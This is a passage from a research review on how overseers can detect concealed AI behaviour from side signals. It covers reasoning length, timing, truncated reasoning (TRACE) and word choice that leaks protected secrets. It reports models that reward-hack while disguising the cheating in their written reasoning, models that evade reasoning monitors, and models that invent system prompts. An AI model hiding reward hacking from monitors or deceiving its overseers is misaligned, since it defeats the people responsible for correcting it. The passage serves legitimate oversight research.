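Morales and colleagues compared truthful and false answers to the same questions, but an overseer who sees a single answer does not know how many tokens a truthful one would have taken. Suppose Gemma needs 200 reasoning tokens to answer an easy question truthfully and 400 for a harder one. With its average increase for lying, a false answer to the easy question would take about 223 tokens. No single threshold separates that lie from both truthful answers, because it takes more tokens than the first and far fewer than the second.

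The gap in Qwen was much wider, so its lies might be easier to pick out. Morales and colleagues have not tested this. They say the necessary next step is to train a classifier on token counts from truthful and untruthful answers, then try it on new ones. Even if the classifier worked, this would at first show only that it could detect models following an instruction to lie. Two of the three models were small, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

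Gemma was 4.9 times as likely to answer without any reasoning in the truth-teller role as in the liar role, but only 1.3 times as likely to answer with reasoning in the liar role as in the truth-teller role. The absence of reasoning would thus be moderate evidence that this model was following the truthful instruction, but its presence would hardly change the odds.

### When the amount of reasoning depends on a secret

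Reasoning length can also vary with the content of a secret that a model refuses to state, as the cryptographer Matthew Green described in his 2026 blog post *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. The OpenAI and Anthropic APIs send developers an encrypted copy of the hidden reasoning, which the developer's software returns with the next request so the model can continue from it. Only the provider can decrypt the copy, but the developer can see its length. OpenAI also reports the number of reasoning tokens, and anyone can time the reply.

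Green placed a secret in a model's instructions and told the model never to disclose it. For certain requests, the visible answers stayed the same while the amount of hidden reasoning varied with the secret. In one demonstration, Green made ten attempts at each digit of an eight-digit binary secret and sorted the encrypted reasoning by whether it was short or long. Waiting time alone gave a very similar signal, which suggests that people using an ordinary chat window could also detect the leak.

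The finding shows that encrypted reasoning can still leak a secret. It doesn't show that a model reasons for longer just because it is keeping a secret, since the requests in this case made the model do different amounts of work depending on the secret.

Green also tried to recover the system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its own model, and concluded that models accessed through the programming interface have none. The models nevertheless claimed to have them and, when pushed, invented plausible ones. Several promising results turned out to be false. In the earlier demonstration, Green knew the secret and could tell whether the inference was right.

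The providers did not treat the finding as a serious vulnerability. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the finding, and Green's scripts reached the company too late. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might change its documentation to warn developers. In August 2026, Green added that a group of European researchers had turned the ideas in the post into a working attack.

Green argues that changing the encryption cannot remove this leak, because the leak comes from the reasoning itself. A model could check whether a request is acceptable before reasoning about it, but that check often requires reasoning too. Padding every reply to the same length and time would hide the difference, but it would make short replies as slow as long ones.

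### Timing a model through shared hardware

An observer may be able to time a reply without receiving it. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied servers on which different customers use separate graphics processors, the chips that run most large language models. The processors share the server's main memory, so heavy use by one can slightly delay another. By timing only its own memory access, a program on one processor could estimate how long a model on another spent generating an answer, and therefore how long the answer was.

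When the researchers fixed the length of each answer in advance, the rank correlation between estimated and actual length was about 0.99 for the best results, where 1 means that the two orderings match exactly. It was 0.71 to 0.80 in a test where the model could end its answer at any point up to a maximum length. These figures apply only when the program could detect where one request ended and the next began, which it did in six of nine new runs with the three larger models. On most models, timing was no better for sorting answers into short, medium and long than a cruder measure of how busy the processor was.

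Song and colleagues also used the estimated length to infer whether a model had refused a request. On the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, their balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for refusals and for ordinary answers, was 95.5%. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, two runs gave 65% and 82%, and a third failed. Llama-3.1-8B took far less time to refuse than to answer, but none of its three runs produced a usable result. Mistral-7B rarely refused prohibited requests and instead answered them at full length, so there was no difference in timing to detect.

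A short generation time is therefore a sign of refusal only if the model is known to give short refusals. Even then, it doesn't indicate what the model declined to say.

### Noise and baselines

Response time is a less reliable measure than a token count because it also depends on the system that runs the model. In the data from Morales and colleagues, the rank correlation between time and reasoning tokens was 0.97 for Gemma and above 0.99 for Qwen, which both ran locally. It was 0.78 for GPT-OSS, which they reached over the internet. They also cite 2024 measurements by Zhang and colleagues, in which the correlation between time and token count was at least 0.987 for local models but 0.37 for GPT-4o over the internet.

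Several things can weaken the relationship between response time and the amount of reasoning. A long prompt takes more time to process than a short one, even if the answers are the same length. On a busy server, a request may wait in a queue before the model starts. Servers also commonly process several users' requests in a batch, so the speed of one answer can depend on what other people are asking. A service may send two identical requests to different machines, one of which may be faster or closer to the user.

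The text can also affect the speed. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens ahead and the main model accepts those that match its own choices. As *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) explains, the number of accepted tokens depends on the text. A predictable passage can therefore appear sooner than an unusual one of the same length.

Song and colleagues had related problems with their memory measurements. Their program's normal read time drifted over several minutes, so a fixed threshold worked poorly. Requests a second or less apart appeared as one, and they usually could not separate two answers generated at the same time. The method could not detect whether the model was active on a widely used type of serving software that moved data to memory in short bursts.

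A token count reported by the provider avoids the noise from queues, batches and networks. It still varies from run to run because models usually generate text partly at random, so a single count is not a dependable baseline either. To account for variation, the studies compared each measurement with something as similar as possible.

| Study or test | Measurement | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed information test | Time to respond to a probe | The same person's times for irrelevant items |
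| Morales and colleagues | Reasoning tokens in the liar and indifferent roles | The same model's answers to the same questions as a truth-teller |
| Yuan and colleagues | Honesty after reasoning | The same model's immediate choices in the same dilemmas |
| Green | Size of the encrypted reasoning, and waiting time | Replies that depended on a secret value Green had set |
| Song and colleagues | Time for which memory access stayed slow | The program's own recent read times, and earlier answers of known length |

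The order of the measurements matters too. In the concealed information test, probes and irrelevant items appear in random order, so that tiredness or practice affects both. Morales and colleagues randomized the order of the three roles to reduce the effect of network problems and hardware load, and Song and colleagues did the same with the conditions in their controlled tests. If an overseer instead collected all the baseline runs at night and timed the suspect answers the next afternoon, a difference in server load could look like a difference in the agent's behavior.

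## Detecting a concealed shortcut from how little reasoning an answer needed

A model that takes a shortcut can still write out plausible working. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models on math problems that included the correct answer disguised as a problem number. One problem, whose answer is 48, asks how many ways seven books can be arranged on a shelf under certain rules. The model's working ends with the product 2! × 2! × 3! × 4, which is 96, but the model wrote that it equals 48. It did not mention that 48 appeared before the question as the problem number.

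An overseer can often catch reward hacking by reading a model's reasoning, or by having a second model, called a monitor, read it. This works if the model writes that it will use the loophole, but many models leave that out. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gave four models documents about a testing environment and then trained them on coding tasks. All four learned to cheat. Their reasoning hid or disguised the cheating about 30% of the time for two Qwen models and nearly always for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, although nothing in the training rewarded concealment.

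### How TRACE works

Wang and colleagues' method, TRACE (short for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), starts from the premise that exploiting a loophole is usually easier than doing the task. A model that relies on a loophole should then be able to earn its reward after only a little of its written reasoning. For each response, the method has four steps:

1. Cut the reasoning at several points, for example after each fifth.
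2. At each cut, insert the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so that the model has to answer at once.
3. Grade these forced answers with the grader from training, including any loophole it has, to estimate the expected reward at that cut.
4. Plot the expected reward against the share of the reasoning kept, and take the area under the curve.

For math problems, Wang and colleagues sampled five answers at each cut and measured the share that earned the reward. For coding problems, they generated one program per cut and scored it by the share of tests it passed, or gave it full marks if it used a loophole in the grader.

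If the cuts are evenly spaced, the area is roughly the average of the rewards. A model that earns 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1 after successive fifths of its reasoning scores 0.94, while one that earns 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 scores 0.36. Both end with the full reward, but the high score is suspicious because the first model hardly needed its reasoning.

Wang and colleagues set TRACE's threshold at the model's average score before training, assuming that it did not cheat at that stage. Before training, the model mostly solves the easiest problems, so its average shows how early an honest answer to an easy problem tends to appear. TRACE flags a response if the trained model needs even less of its reasoning on a harder problem. But a model may already use hints before training, in which case the threshold would be too high and TRACE would miss hacks.

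Lanham and colleagues had already forced early answers in 2023 to check whether a model's early answer matched its final one. Wang and colleagues looked at the reward for early answers instead, because a cheating model's answers can change while all of them still pass. In one of their experiments, the grader accepted any negative number, and a model gave one at every point where its reasoning was cut off.

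### Experiments with planted loopholes

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. They planted four loopholes, which let them check afterwards whether a response had depended on one.

| Task | Planted loophole | Check for a true hack |
|---|---|---|
| Math | The correct answer precedes the question, disguised as a problem number | The model fails when the number is wrong |
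| Math | The grader accepts any negative number | The answer fails with a sound grader |
| Coding | The prompt contains a solution and tells the model not to use it, or to admit it | The model fails when the solution is wrong |
| Coding | The grader accepts any program that contains the word "else" | The program fails with a sound grader |

These checks are counterfactual tests of what would have happened without the loophole. Giving the model a wrong hint is a stricter test than giving it no hint, because a model that copies the hint will copy the mistake.

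In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with a hint in every prompt and tested it on prompts with and without hints. They measured detection by F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right, $P$, with the share of hacks caught, $R$, as $2PR/(P+R)$. In math, TRACE reached nearly 1.0, while a monitor with 72 billion parameters leveled off near 0.7. In coding, TRACE scored 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor scored less than 0.1. The math monitor mostly relied on logical errors in the working. The coding monitor had little to find because the trained model copied the solution and wrote a plausible explanation for it.

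Many of the honest answers in that experiment came from prompts with no hint, so a method that only detected hints would have done fairly well. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in another experiment, where they gave the same hints to models trained without any loophole. TRACE still beat the monitors in math and coding. It also scored above 0.8 on math when only a quarter of the training problems contained a hint, or when the faulty grader applied to only half of them.

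The coding score of 0.6 is less impressive than the gap between the two methods suggests. If half the responses were hacks, flagging every response would score 0.67. F1 also does not count the honest answers a method correctly clears, so an overseer cannot determine the false-positive rate from it.

The monitors were fairly old models, but newer ones also miss many hacks. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) introduces a set of 517 coding sessions that is also named TRACE but is unrelated. GPT-5.2 detected 45% of the hacks when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it could compare several.

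Wang and colleagues also tried to use the scores to find a loophole. They sorted responses into two groups by score and asked a language model what distinguished the groups. The model identified the disguised answers, which it failed to do when a monitor's verdicts defined the groups. However, its instructions said that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question, so the experiment is weak evidence that the method can find a loophole nobody suspects.

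### Why the length of the reasoning did not work

Wang and colleagues tracked the length of the reasoning during training and found that it changed in much the same way in models that learned to cheat and models that did not. The TRACE score rose sharply only in the cheating models, though it takes much more compute than counting tokens because it requires forcing dozens of early answers.

Length includes everything the model writes, whether or not the answer depends on it. A model that has copied an answer may still write a full solution to justify it. In one case, a cheating model first calculated a different answer and then "corrected" it to match the hint, which made the reasoning longer and made it look more careful. The forced answers showed that the model could have given the hinted answer much earlier.

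*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) also found no clear difference between hacks and honest responses in character, word or sentence counts. Morales and colleagues' token counts under instructions to lie measure how much a model wrote, not how much of it the answer required.

### When honest answers also come early

An easy question can produce the same curve as a shortcut. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) forced early answers from two large models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B, on questions with no loophole. On general-knowledge questions, which mostly require recall, the forced answers often matched the final ones from the beginning of the reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the match started near chance and improved gradually.

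The problem may grow as models improve. Boppana and colleagues compared versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, using classifiers trained on the models' internal activity. On the general-knowledge questions, the classifiers generally predicted the final answer earlier in larger models, although the versions with 7 to 32 billion parameters differed little. A threshold chosen for one model may therefore be wrong for another.

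A model can reach its answer early even on a hard question if reasoning adds little. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model that predicts future events gave its usual answer to 67% of the questions when it had to answer without reasoning, and reasoning improved its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Wang and colleagues noticed something similar after training models on multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, where a model can guess from a short list. They also warn that training may teach a model to keep writing after it has settled on an answer, which would raise its scores on every question. They suggest measuring this effect on questions known to have no loophole, but they did not do so.

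Memorized answers are harder to classify. A model that saw a test question during training can answer without working it out, which is a kind of shortcut but doesn't exploit a flaw in the grader. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looks for memorization by removing the reasoning entirely, then comparing results on the original questions with results on versions that have new numbers but the same logic. In one example, a stack of 6 books is 12 inches thick with 80 pages to the inch, so each book has 160 pages. The altered version has 5 notebooks, 15 inches and 90 pages to the inch, so the answer is 270.

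Without reasoning, a Qwen math model answered 49% of the questions from a benchmark it had trained on, but only 31% of the altered versions. On a benchmark published after its training, it answered 23% of the originals and 22% of the altered versions. This comparison separates memory from the ability to calculate without writing anything down, but only for the benchmark as a whole. It cannot show whether the model remembered any particular answer.

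### When a shortcut takes effort

Good evidence suggests that models cheat more when the task is harder. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had five recent models play puzzles such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi with access to files that contained the solution and a bug they could exploit. For most models and games, the share of attempts that involved cheating rose steadily with difficulty.

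Finding the shortcut can still take a long time. In sequences of ten Wordle games, models often played several games before they first read the file with the answer. Once they had read it, they almost always cheated again. TRACE measures only how quickly a model can use the shortcut once the model has it, so it cannot measure the search.

Wang and colleagues made the shortcut harder to use by replacing a hint such as 12 with an expression such as 3 × 3 + 3. Qwen2.5-7B took longer to learn to exploit these hints, but it eventually earned nearly the full reward on hints that required up to three steps of calculation. It had to do the calculation in its written reasoning, where the largest monitor could catch it, so reading the reasoning worked better for these hints than for a hint the model could simply copy.

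Other shortcuts take a lot of work. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) describe a problem that asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model estimated their size from the product's sixth root, tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied candidates until one set matched. The answer was right, but the model skipped the number theory the problem was meant to test. Ren and colleagues did not try TRACE on such cases, but it would probably give this response a low score because the answer appears only when the search ends.

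Shortcuts of this broader type, which also include guessing a formula and checking it, appeared in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. A panel of language models identified them by reading the solutions. Compared with human experts, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions, so the true rates are probably higher. Not everyone would call all of these shortcuts reward hacking, and some are stated openly, as when one model wrote, "I will bet on a small solution I missed".

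### When there is no reasoning to cut

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to write code containing "else" without any reasoning. They left this model out of the comparison because it produced no reasoning for TRACE or a reasoning monitor to analyze.

An overseer with white-box access can also use classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, as Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *HACKTRACE* with Qwen3-8B while it wrote code. When the classifiers also used some features of the finished files, they scored a hack above an honest attempt at the same problem 99.7% of the time on average. Their training data included failed hacks, such as deleting one failing test when another still fails. TRACE would tend to miss these because an attempt that earns no reward produces no early rise in the curve. Jiang and colleagues did not include TRACE in their comparison, and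 they tested only one model on programming problems.

### Later tests of TRACE

Wang, Pham and colleagues reran TRACE in 2026 on the same types of math and coding loopholes and on multiple-choice logic questions. Xinpeng Wang was also a lead author of the original study, so the replication was not fully independent. TRACE scored about 60% on coding, as before, and about 60% on logic. In math it reached at most 53% early in training, before cheating had become dominant and when an overseer would most want to detect it. The team's own method, GRIFT, scored around 80% on coding and logic. It needs a few labeled examples and uses gradients, which describe how the model's weights would have to change to make a response more likely.

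They also used each method to remove suspected hacks from a set of rewarded responses, trained a model further on the rest, and measured how many problems it could then really solve.

| Further training | Math | Coding | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| On a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| On responses selected with TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| On responses selected with GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

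TRACE improved on a random selection in math and logic. In coding it was no better, and the model ended up worse than before.

### What access the method needs

TRACE requires the overseer to see the model's full reasoning, cut it short, and make the model answer from that point. This takes more than ordinary black-box access, though it does not use the model's weights or internal activity. Developers can do it with their own models, as can anyone who runs an open-weight model, but users of a commercial service that hides its reasoning cannot. Lan and colleagues partly got around this by telling commercial models to give only the final answer. They caution that such instructions may work less well as models come to rely more on reasoning, and the approach gives only the first point on the curve.

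The overseer also needs the grader, which rules out many tasks that have no automatic score. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, removed this requirement by comparing the forced answers with the model's final answer. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model 50 grade-school math problems, once normally and once with the answer as a hint. The model typically settled on its final answer after 3% of the reasoning with the hint and after 73% without it. When one response with the hint and one without it were chosen at random, the model had settled later in the one without it about 88% of the time.

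This test is much easier than the one Wang and colleagues set. The hint stayed in the prompt when the model gave its early answers, so the model could repeat the hint whether or not its original solution had relied on it. The model gave early answers to some easy problems in both conditions. The method is also slow. Shen and colleagues cut the reasoning every 30 tokens and sampled five answers each time, so a 600-token solution needs about 100 extra answers.

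## What word choice and other output reveal about a protected fact

Counting a model's reasoning tokens or cutting its reasoning short requires some access to the reasoning. An overseer with only the finished text can still examine its subject and which words and numbers are present or missing. The lighthouse keeper's story described earlier comes from an experiment of this kind. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The 15 secret words included objects such as "violin", abstractions such as "patience" and plain words such as "invoice".

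A second model, the guesser, then read two stories by the same writer and chose which one had a given word as its secret. The guesser was normally another copy of the writer. Random guessing would be right half the time. Some models tended to pick whichever story came first, so Holtzman and West showed each pair in both orders.

### Guessing a secret word from a story

None of the stories contained the secret word. The table gives the share of correct choices under this instruction and under a stronger one to avoid anything a reader could associate with the word. The last column comes from a harder test, run under the first instruction, in which the guesser read one story and had up to 20 attempts to name the word.

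| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid every association | Exact word named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 of 30 |

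Each percentage rests on about 420 comparisons, but these reuse the same 15 stories, one for each word. The significance tests treat the comparisons as independent, so they overstate the certainty of the results. Repeating the experiment with two other sets of 15 words provides better support, with the top four models scoring between 60% and 78%.

The information is in the text, so a guesser does not need to share the writer's habits to find it. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in 87% of comparisons between DeepSeek's stories, while DeepSeek itself chose correctly in 78%. A low score may therefore reflect a weak guesser rather than a lack of information.

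An overseer would seldom have the help that the guessers had. In the two-story test, the guesser knew the candidate word. It also knew the word in a variant where only one story had a secret behind it, so the variant does not show whether a reader could tell that something was hidden without knowing what to look for. In the harder test, the guesser could see its earlier wrong guesses, but outside an experiment nobody would tell an overseer that a guess was wrong.

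A recognizable theme also shows only that a word influenced the story, not that the writer was concealing it. When Holtzman and West supplied the word without asking for secrecy, the guesser was right 97% to 100% of the time for four of the five models they tested. Telling the models not to reveal the word lowered the guesser's accuracy by 20 to 27 percentage points for three of those models, but accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 was 78% with or without the instruction. *Guilt by Association* (2026) reports that irrelevant details affect a model's text even when they concern someone else. After reading that Henry likes koalas, a model may complete a sentence about Michael's favorite food differently. An unexpected theme in an agent's writing may therefore come from something in its context that was never secret.

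### Why short jokes revealed nothing

When Holtzman and West requested a short joke instead of a story, the guesser's scores fell to between 46% and 55%. Several models produced the same stock joke whatever the secret was. Claude Opus 4.6 used the joke about why scientists don't trust atoms ("Because they make up everything") for 11 of the 15 secret words, and a single joke about a library for the other four.

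Length only partly explains how much a text reveals about the secret. Jokes with several paragraphs of setup gave scores of 70% for DeepSeek and 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five-paragraph essays were nearly as long as the stories, yet only Llama 4 scored clearly above chance on them, apparently because the secret affected its choice of topic. One of its essays praised live music when the word was "violin". Holtzman and West attribute the difference between stories and essays to the number of free choices. A story needs a setting, characters and a conflict, and the secret can decide any choice between options that would otherwise be about equally likely.

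The short jokes may have carried some information. With no secret, Claude Opus 4.6 told the library joke all 15 times, so the atoms joke appeared only when it had been given a secret. However, only the no-secret instructions called the model a creative writer, and that difference may account for the change. An observer could have used this pattern by comparing the jokes with a baseline set, but not by looking for themes.

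### Avoiding a subject also leaves a trace

The stronger instruction pushed six of the seven scores far below 50%. When told to avoid every association with "patience", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who hurls a plate at a wall and drives off at more than 90 miles an hour. The guesser looks for the story that better fits "patience", so it tends to choose the other story.

A guesser that is nearly always wrong is as useful as one that is nearly always right, because an observer can reverse its answers. A guesser that is right half the time gives no information. Reversing the guesses about GPT-5.4's stories raises their accuracy from 8.8% to 91.2%, which removes at least 0.57 of the one bit of uncertainty in a choice between two equally likely stories. The highest score in the table under the ordinary instruction, 79.3% for Llama 4, removes at least 0.26 bits. By this measure, the stories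 GPT-5.4 wrote under the stronger instruction revealed more than any other set in the table.

However, the observer has to know when to reverse the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.1% under one instruction and 25.0% under the other. If half its stories came from each instruction and the observer could not tell which, taking every answer at face value would be right only about 52% of the time. Tests with known secrets can show whether to reverse the answers for a given model and instruction, but an overseer may not know which instruction an agent is following.

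An average near 50% can also hide strong effects in opposite directions. Under the ordinary instruction, the guesser for GPT-5.4 was right every time about "entropy" and 86% of the time about "justice", but never about "bracket" and only 4% of the time about "copper". Reversing all the guesser's answers would make it mostly wrong about the first two words.

Reversal works because there are only two options, so rejecting one leaves the other. Without a list of candidates, a guesser who learns that a story has nothing to do with patience still has almost every other word to choose from. Across seven models, the guesser named the exact word in 45 of 210 attempts under the ordinary instruction and in 2 of 210 under the stronger one.

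Holtzman and West also told guessers to look for conspicuous gaps and subjects the writer seemed to be avoiding. This raised the score to 59.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 69.8% for Grok 4. But the added instruction did not work noticeably better than reversing the ordinary guesser's answers for any of the six models they tested. It worked much worse for GPT-5.4, where the score rose from 8.8% to 42.9%, which is closer to chance and therefore less informative.

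Readers can more easily notice what a model leaves out if they know what it usually writes. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to avoid every association with a secret word, it set at least 10 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including those for the secrets "violin", "copper" and "entropy". When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. That story reveals nothing by itself, but a reader who had seen the others might notice that the lighthouse was missing.

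### What happens when a decoy is present

In another version of the experiment, Holtzman and West told five models to keep one word secret and focus on a different word, the decoy. For Llama 4, the guesser's score for the real secret fell to 51%, while its score for the decoy was 71%. For DeepSeek and Claude Opus 4.6, the score for the real secret fell by 16 to 19 points but stayed above chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not show this shift. A reader who finds a strong theme in a text may therefore have found the decoy rather than the secret.

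Guessers who had no list of candidate words named the real secret in 12 of 75 trials and the decoy in 9, but never both in the same trial. Holtzman and West take this as evidence that a model writes towards one concept at a time. The evidence is weak because the counts are so small. If the two outcomes were unrelated, guessers would name both words in only one or two trials on average, and there would be about a one in five chance that they never did.

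### Recovering a number from harmless lists

Any capable reader knows what a word is associated with, but numbers have few associations, so Fairoze and colleagues trained separate decoders for each of the eight models in their study. They used 1,000 randomly drawn secrets of each length, with ten responses to each request, and kept a tenth of the secrets for testing. The decoders included two simple statistical methods and four based on small language models. The table shows the best results.

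| Length of the number | Chance of guessing it | Best results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | 10% | 100% for six models, 99% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 37% for GPT-5.4 nano |
| 2 digits | 1% | 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 4 digits | 0.01% | 82% for Claude Opus 4.6, 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 8 digits | 0.000001% | 41% of individual digits for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where chance is 10% |

Fairoze and colleagues report accuracy no better than chance for Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano at four digits or more. But leading digits were generally the easiest to recover. With eight-digit numbers, the best accuracy for the first digit exceeded 30% for Grok 4.1 Fast and every other model except GPT-5.4 nano, and it was 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

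These scores are best cases because Fairoze and colleagues reported, for each model and length, the combination of request and decoder that revealed the most, which favors lucky results. GPT-5.4 nano's best score for the first of eight digits was 19%. On a test of 100 numbers, a decoder that learned nothing would do at least that well about once in 200 tries, and the researchers had many combinations to choose from. Luck cannot explain 82% on four-digit numbers, though. The same decoders gained almost nothing over chance when trained on shuffled secrets.

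Every two-digit number in the test had also appeared in training, so the decoders could score perfectly by recognizing the pattern that went with a familiar number. An observer can arrange this overlap because there are only 100 such numbers to try. In a separate test on ten numbers kept out of training, the decoders got 43% of the digits right for Claude Opus 4.6 and 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests differed in other ways too, so the overlap may not explain the whole drop. At four digits, only 5 of the 98 numbers in the main test had appeared in training, which makes the 82% score there more impressive than the 100% at two digits. At every length, the observer has to know the number of digits beforehand.

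Fairoze and colleagues checked whether output other than digits could reveal a number. They gave six of the models a one-digit secret and 178 requests that real users had sent to a chatbot, then deleted every digit from the replies. Decoders still did better than chance for all six. For Claude Opus 4.6, a decoder that used numerical summaries of each reply's meaning was right 61% of the time, against 10% by chance. For GPT-5.4, response length was the most useful feature, giving 41% accuracy. Open-ended requests had revealed almost nothing in the main experiment, so that failure does not hold for every secret and every decoder. But there were only ten possible secrets, so every value in the test data had again appeared in the training data.

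These experiments used only ordinary requests. Fairoze and colleagues also showed that an attacker who can insert instructions into an agent's input can extract much longer private numbers. Even a refusal can depend on the secret. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) observed this in two of the three models they checked for it in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*.

### How suppression could give a number away

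Fairoze and colleagues propose that much of the leakage comes from suppression, a model's tendency to avoid a value it has been told to protect. If 47 is secret, the model's lists of random two-digit numbers contain 47 less often than they should. They measure this as

$$\text{suppression} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{secret})}{P_{\text{uniform}}}$$

where $P(\text{secret})$ is the share of the $N$-digit numbers in the model's output that match the secret, and $P_{\text{uniform}} = 10^{-N}$ is the share expected if all numbers were equally likely. A model that never produces the secret scores 1, and one that produces it at the expected rate scores 0.

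Suppose a model picks evenly among the other 99 two-digit numbers and never produces the secret. A list of 20 numbers will leave out about 81 of those 99 by chance, so the missing secret hardly stands out. After 200 numbers, about 13 others are still missing, and after 500, usually one or none. A decoder can often find the secret from far fewer numbers because models do not pick evenly. If a model nearly always includes 47 in its lists, a single list without it suggests that 47 is the secret. The decoder therefore has to learn each model's habits from practice runs.

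### Four tests of the explanation

Fairoze and colleagues derived four predictions from this idea. The first is that a decoder should recover the protected number but not other numbers in the same context. To test this, they placed several numbers of the same length alongside the secret. When the context called the protected number a secret code and held few other numbers, the decoders recovered it 38% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, 49% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where chance is 1%. The decoders recovered the other numbers at about the chance rate in every test.

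The result depended heavily on the setting. When the secret was one line in a memory file, surrounded by a biography full of other numbers, recovery fell to 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and to chance for GPT-5.4, but remained at 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four-digit numbers in that setting, recovery was 0.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both rates are many times chance but too low to be much use to an overseer. A real agent's memory is probably closer to this setting than to the one that produced the 82%.

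The second prediction is that models that suppress more leak more. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between suppression and leakage was 0.95. Most of this correlation comes from the contrast between models that leak and models that barely do. Among the three models that Fairoze and colleagues singled out as leaky for this comparison, the correlation was only 0.50. With three models, every possible order gives a correlation of at least 0.50 in one direction or the other, so this figure is not evidence of a relationship. Claude Opus 4.6 suppressed its secret less than GPT-5.4 did (0.63 against 0.69), yet leaked more. Suppression may help separate leaky models from resistant ones, but it does not explain why some leaky models reveal more than others.

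The third prediction concerns the wording of the confidentiality instruction. Fairoze and colleagues tested five versions with decoders trained on only one of them. The decoder for Claude Opus 4.6 got 64% of the digits right under a long, formal policy, but only 5% under a short request to keep the number private, compared with 10% expected by chance. Accuracy varied by a similar amount for GPT-5.4 but stayed between 66% and 71% for Gemini 3.1 Pro under all five. A more forceful instruction seems to make some models leak more. The evidence is limited because each test covered only ten numbers, and a decoder trained on the shorter wording might have detected leaks that this one missed.

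People can react to such instructions in a similar way. In *Don't Talk About Pink Elephants!*, speakers described objects to a listener who could not see everything they saw. If a speaker could see two triangles and the listener could see only the smaller one, the phrase "the small triangle" revealed that there was another. Speakers made such slips more often when the experimenters told them to conceal the hidden object than when they did not.

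The fourth prediction is that further training increases leakage, because it makes models better at following instructions. The test compared training stages of a single open model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, so it doesn't address whether larger models leak more, which researchers dispute. The decoder reduced uncertainty about a two-digit number from 6.64 bits to 2.91 for the model before instruction training and to 1.37 after the final stage, which is consistent with the prediction.

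This supports the prediction about leakage but is weaker evidence for suppression. Even the untrained version leaked more than half of the information before anyone had taught it to obey a request for confidentiality, so something other than obedience may have contributed.

In an independent experiment, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, told Llama-3.1-8B to describe a scene without mentioning a particular concept. The model never used the forbidden words, which appeared in 10% of the descriptions it wrote without that instruction. However, its descriptions were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than those written without the instruction. For example, when it had to avoid self-harm, it often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

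The standardized effect was small (0.23). If the differences follow a normal curve, the description written under the ban would be the closer one in about 59% of pairs, so an overseer could infer very little from a single text. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) reports that a ban can also make a model more likely to produce the forbidden word. Ramnauth and Scassellati did not see this in the text, where asking for the concept brought out far more of it than forbidding it did.

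### What routine replies reveal about a user

Fairoze and colleagues tested whether a personal assistant's writing reveals facts it holds about its user, rather than a single word or random number. They took 15 memories from one user's profile and placed a random selection of them in Claude Opus 4.6's context. The model then did everyday writing tasks, and the classifier described earlier judged from each text whether a particular memory had been in the context. A flag from the classifier only doubled the odds that the memory had been there.

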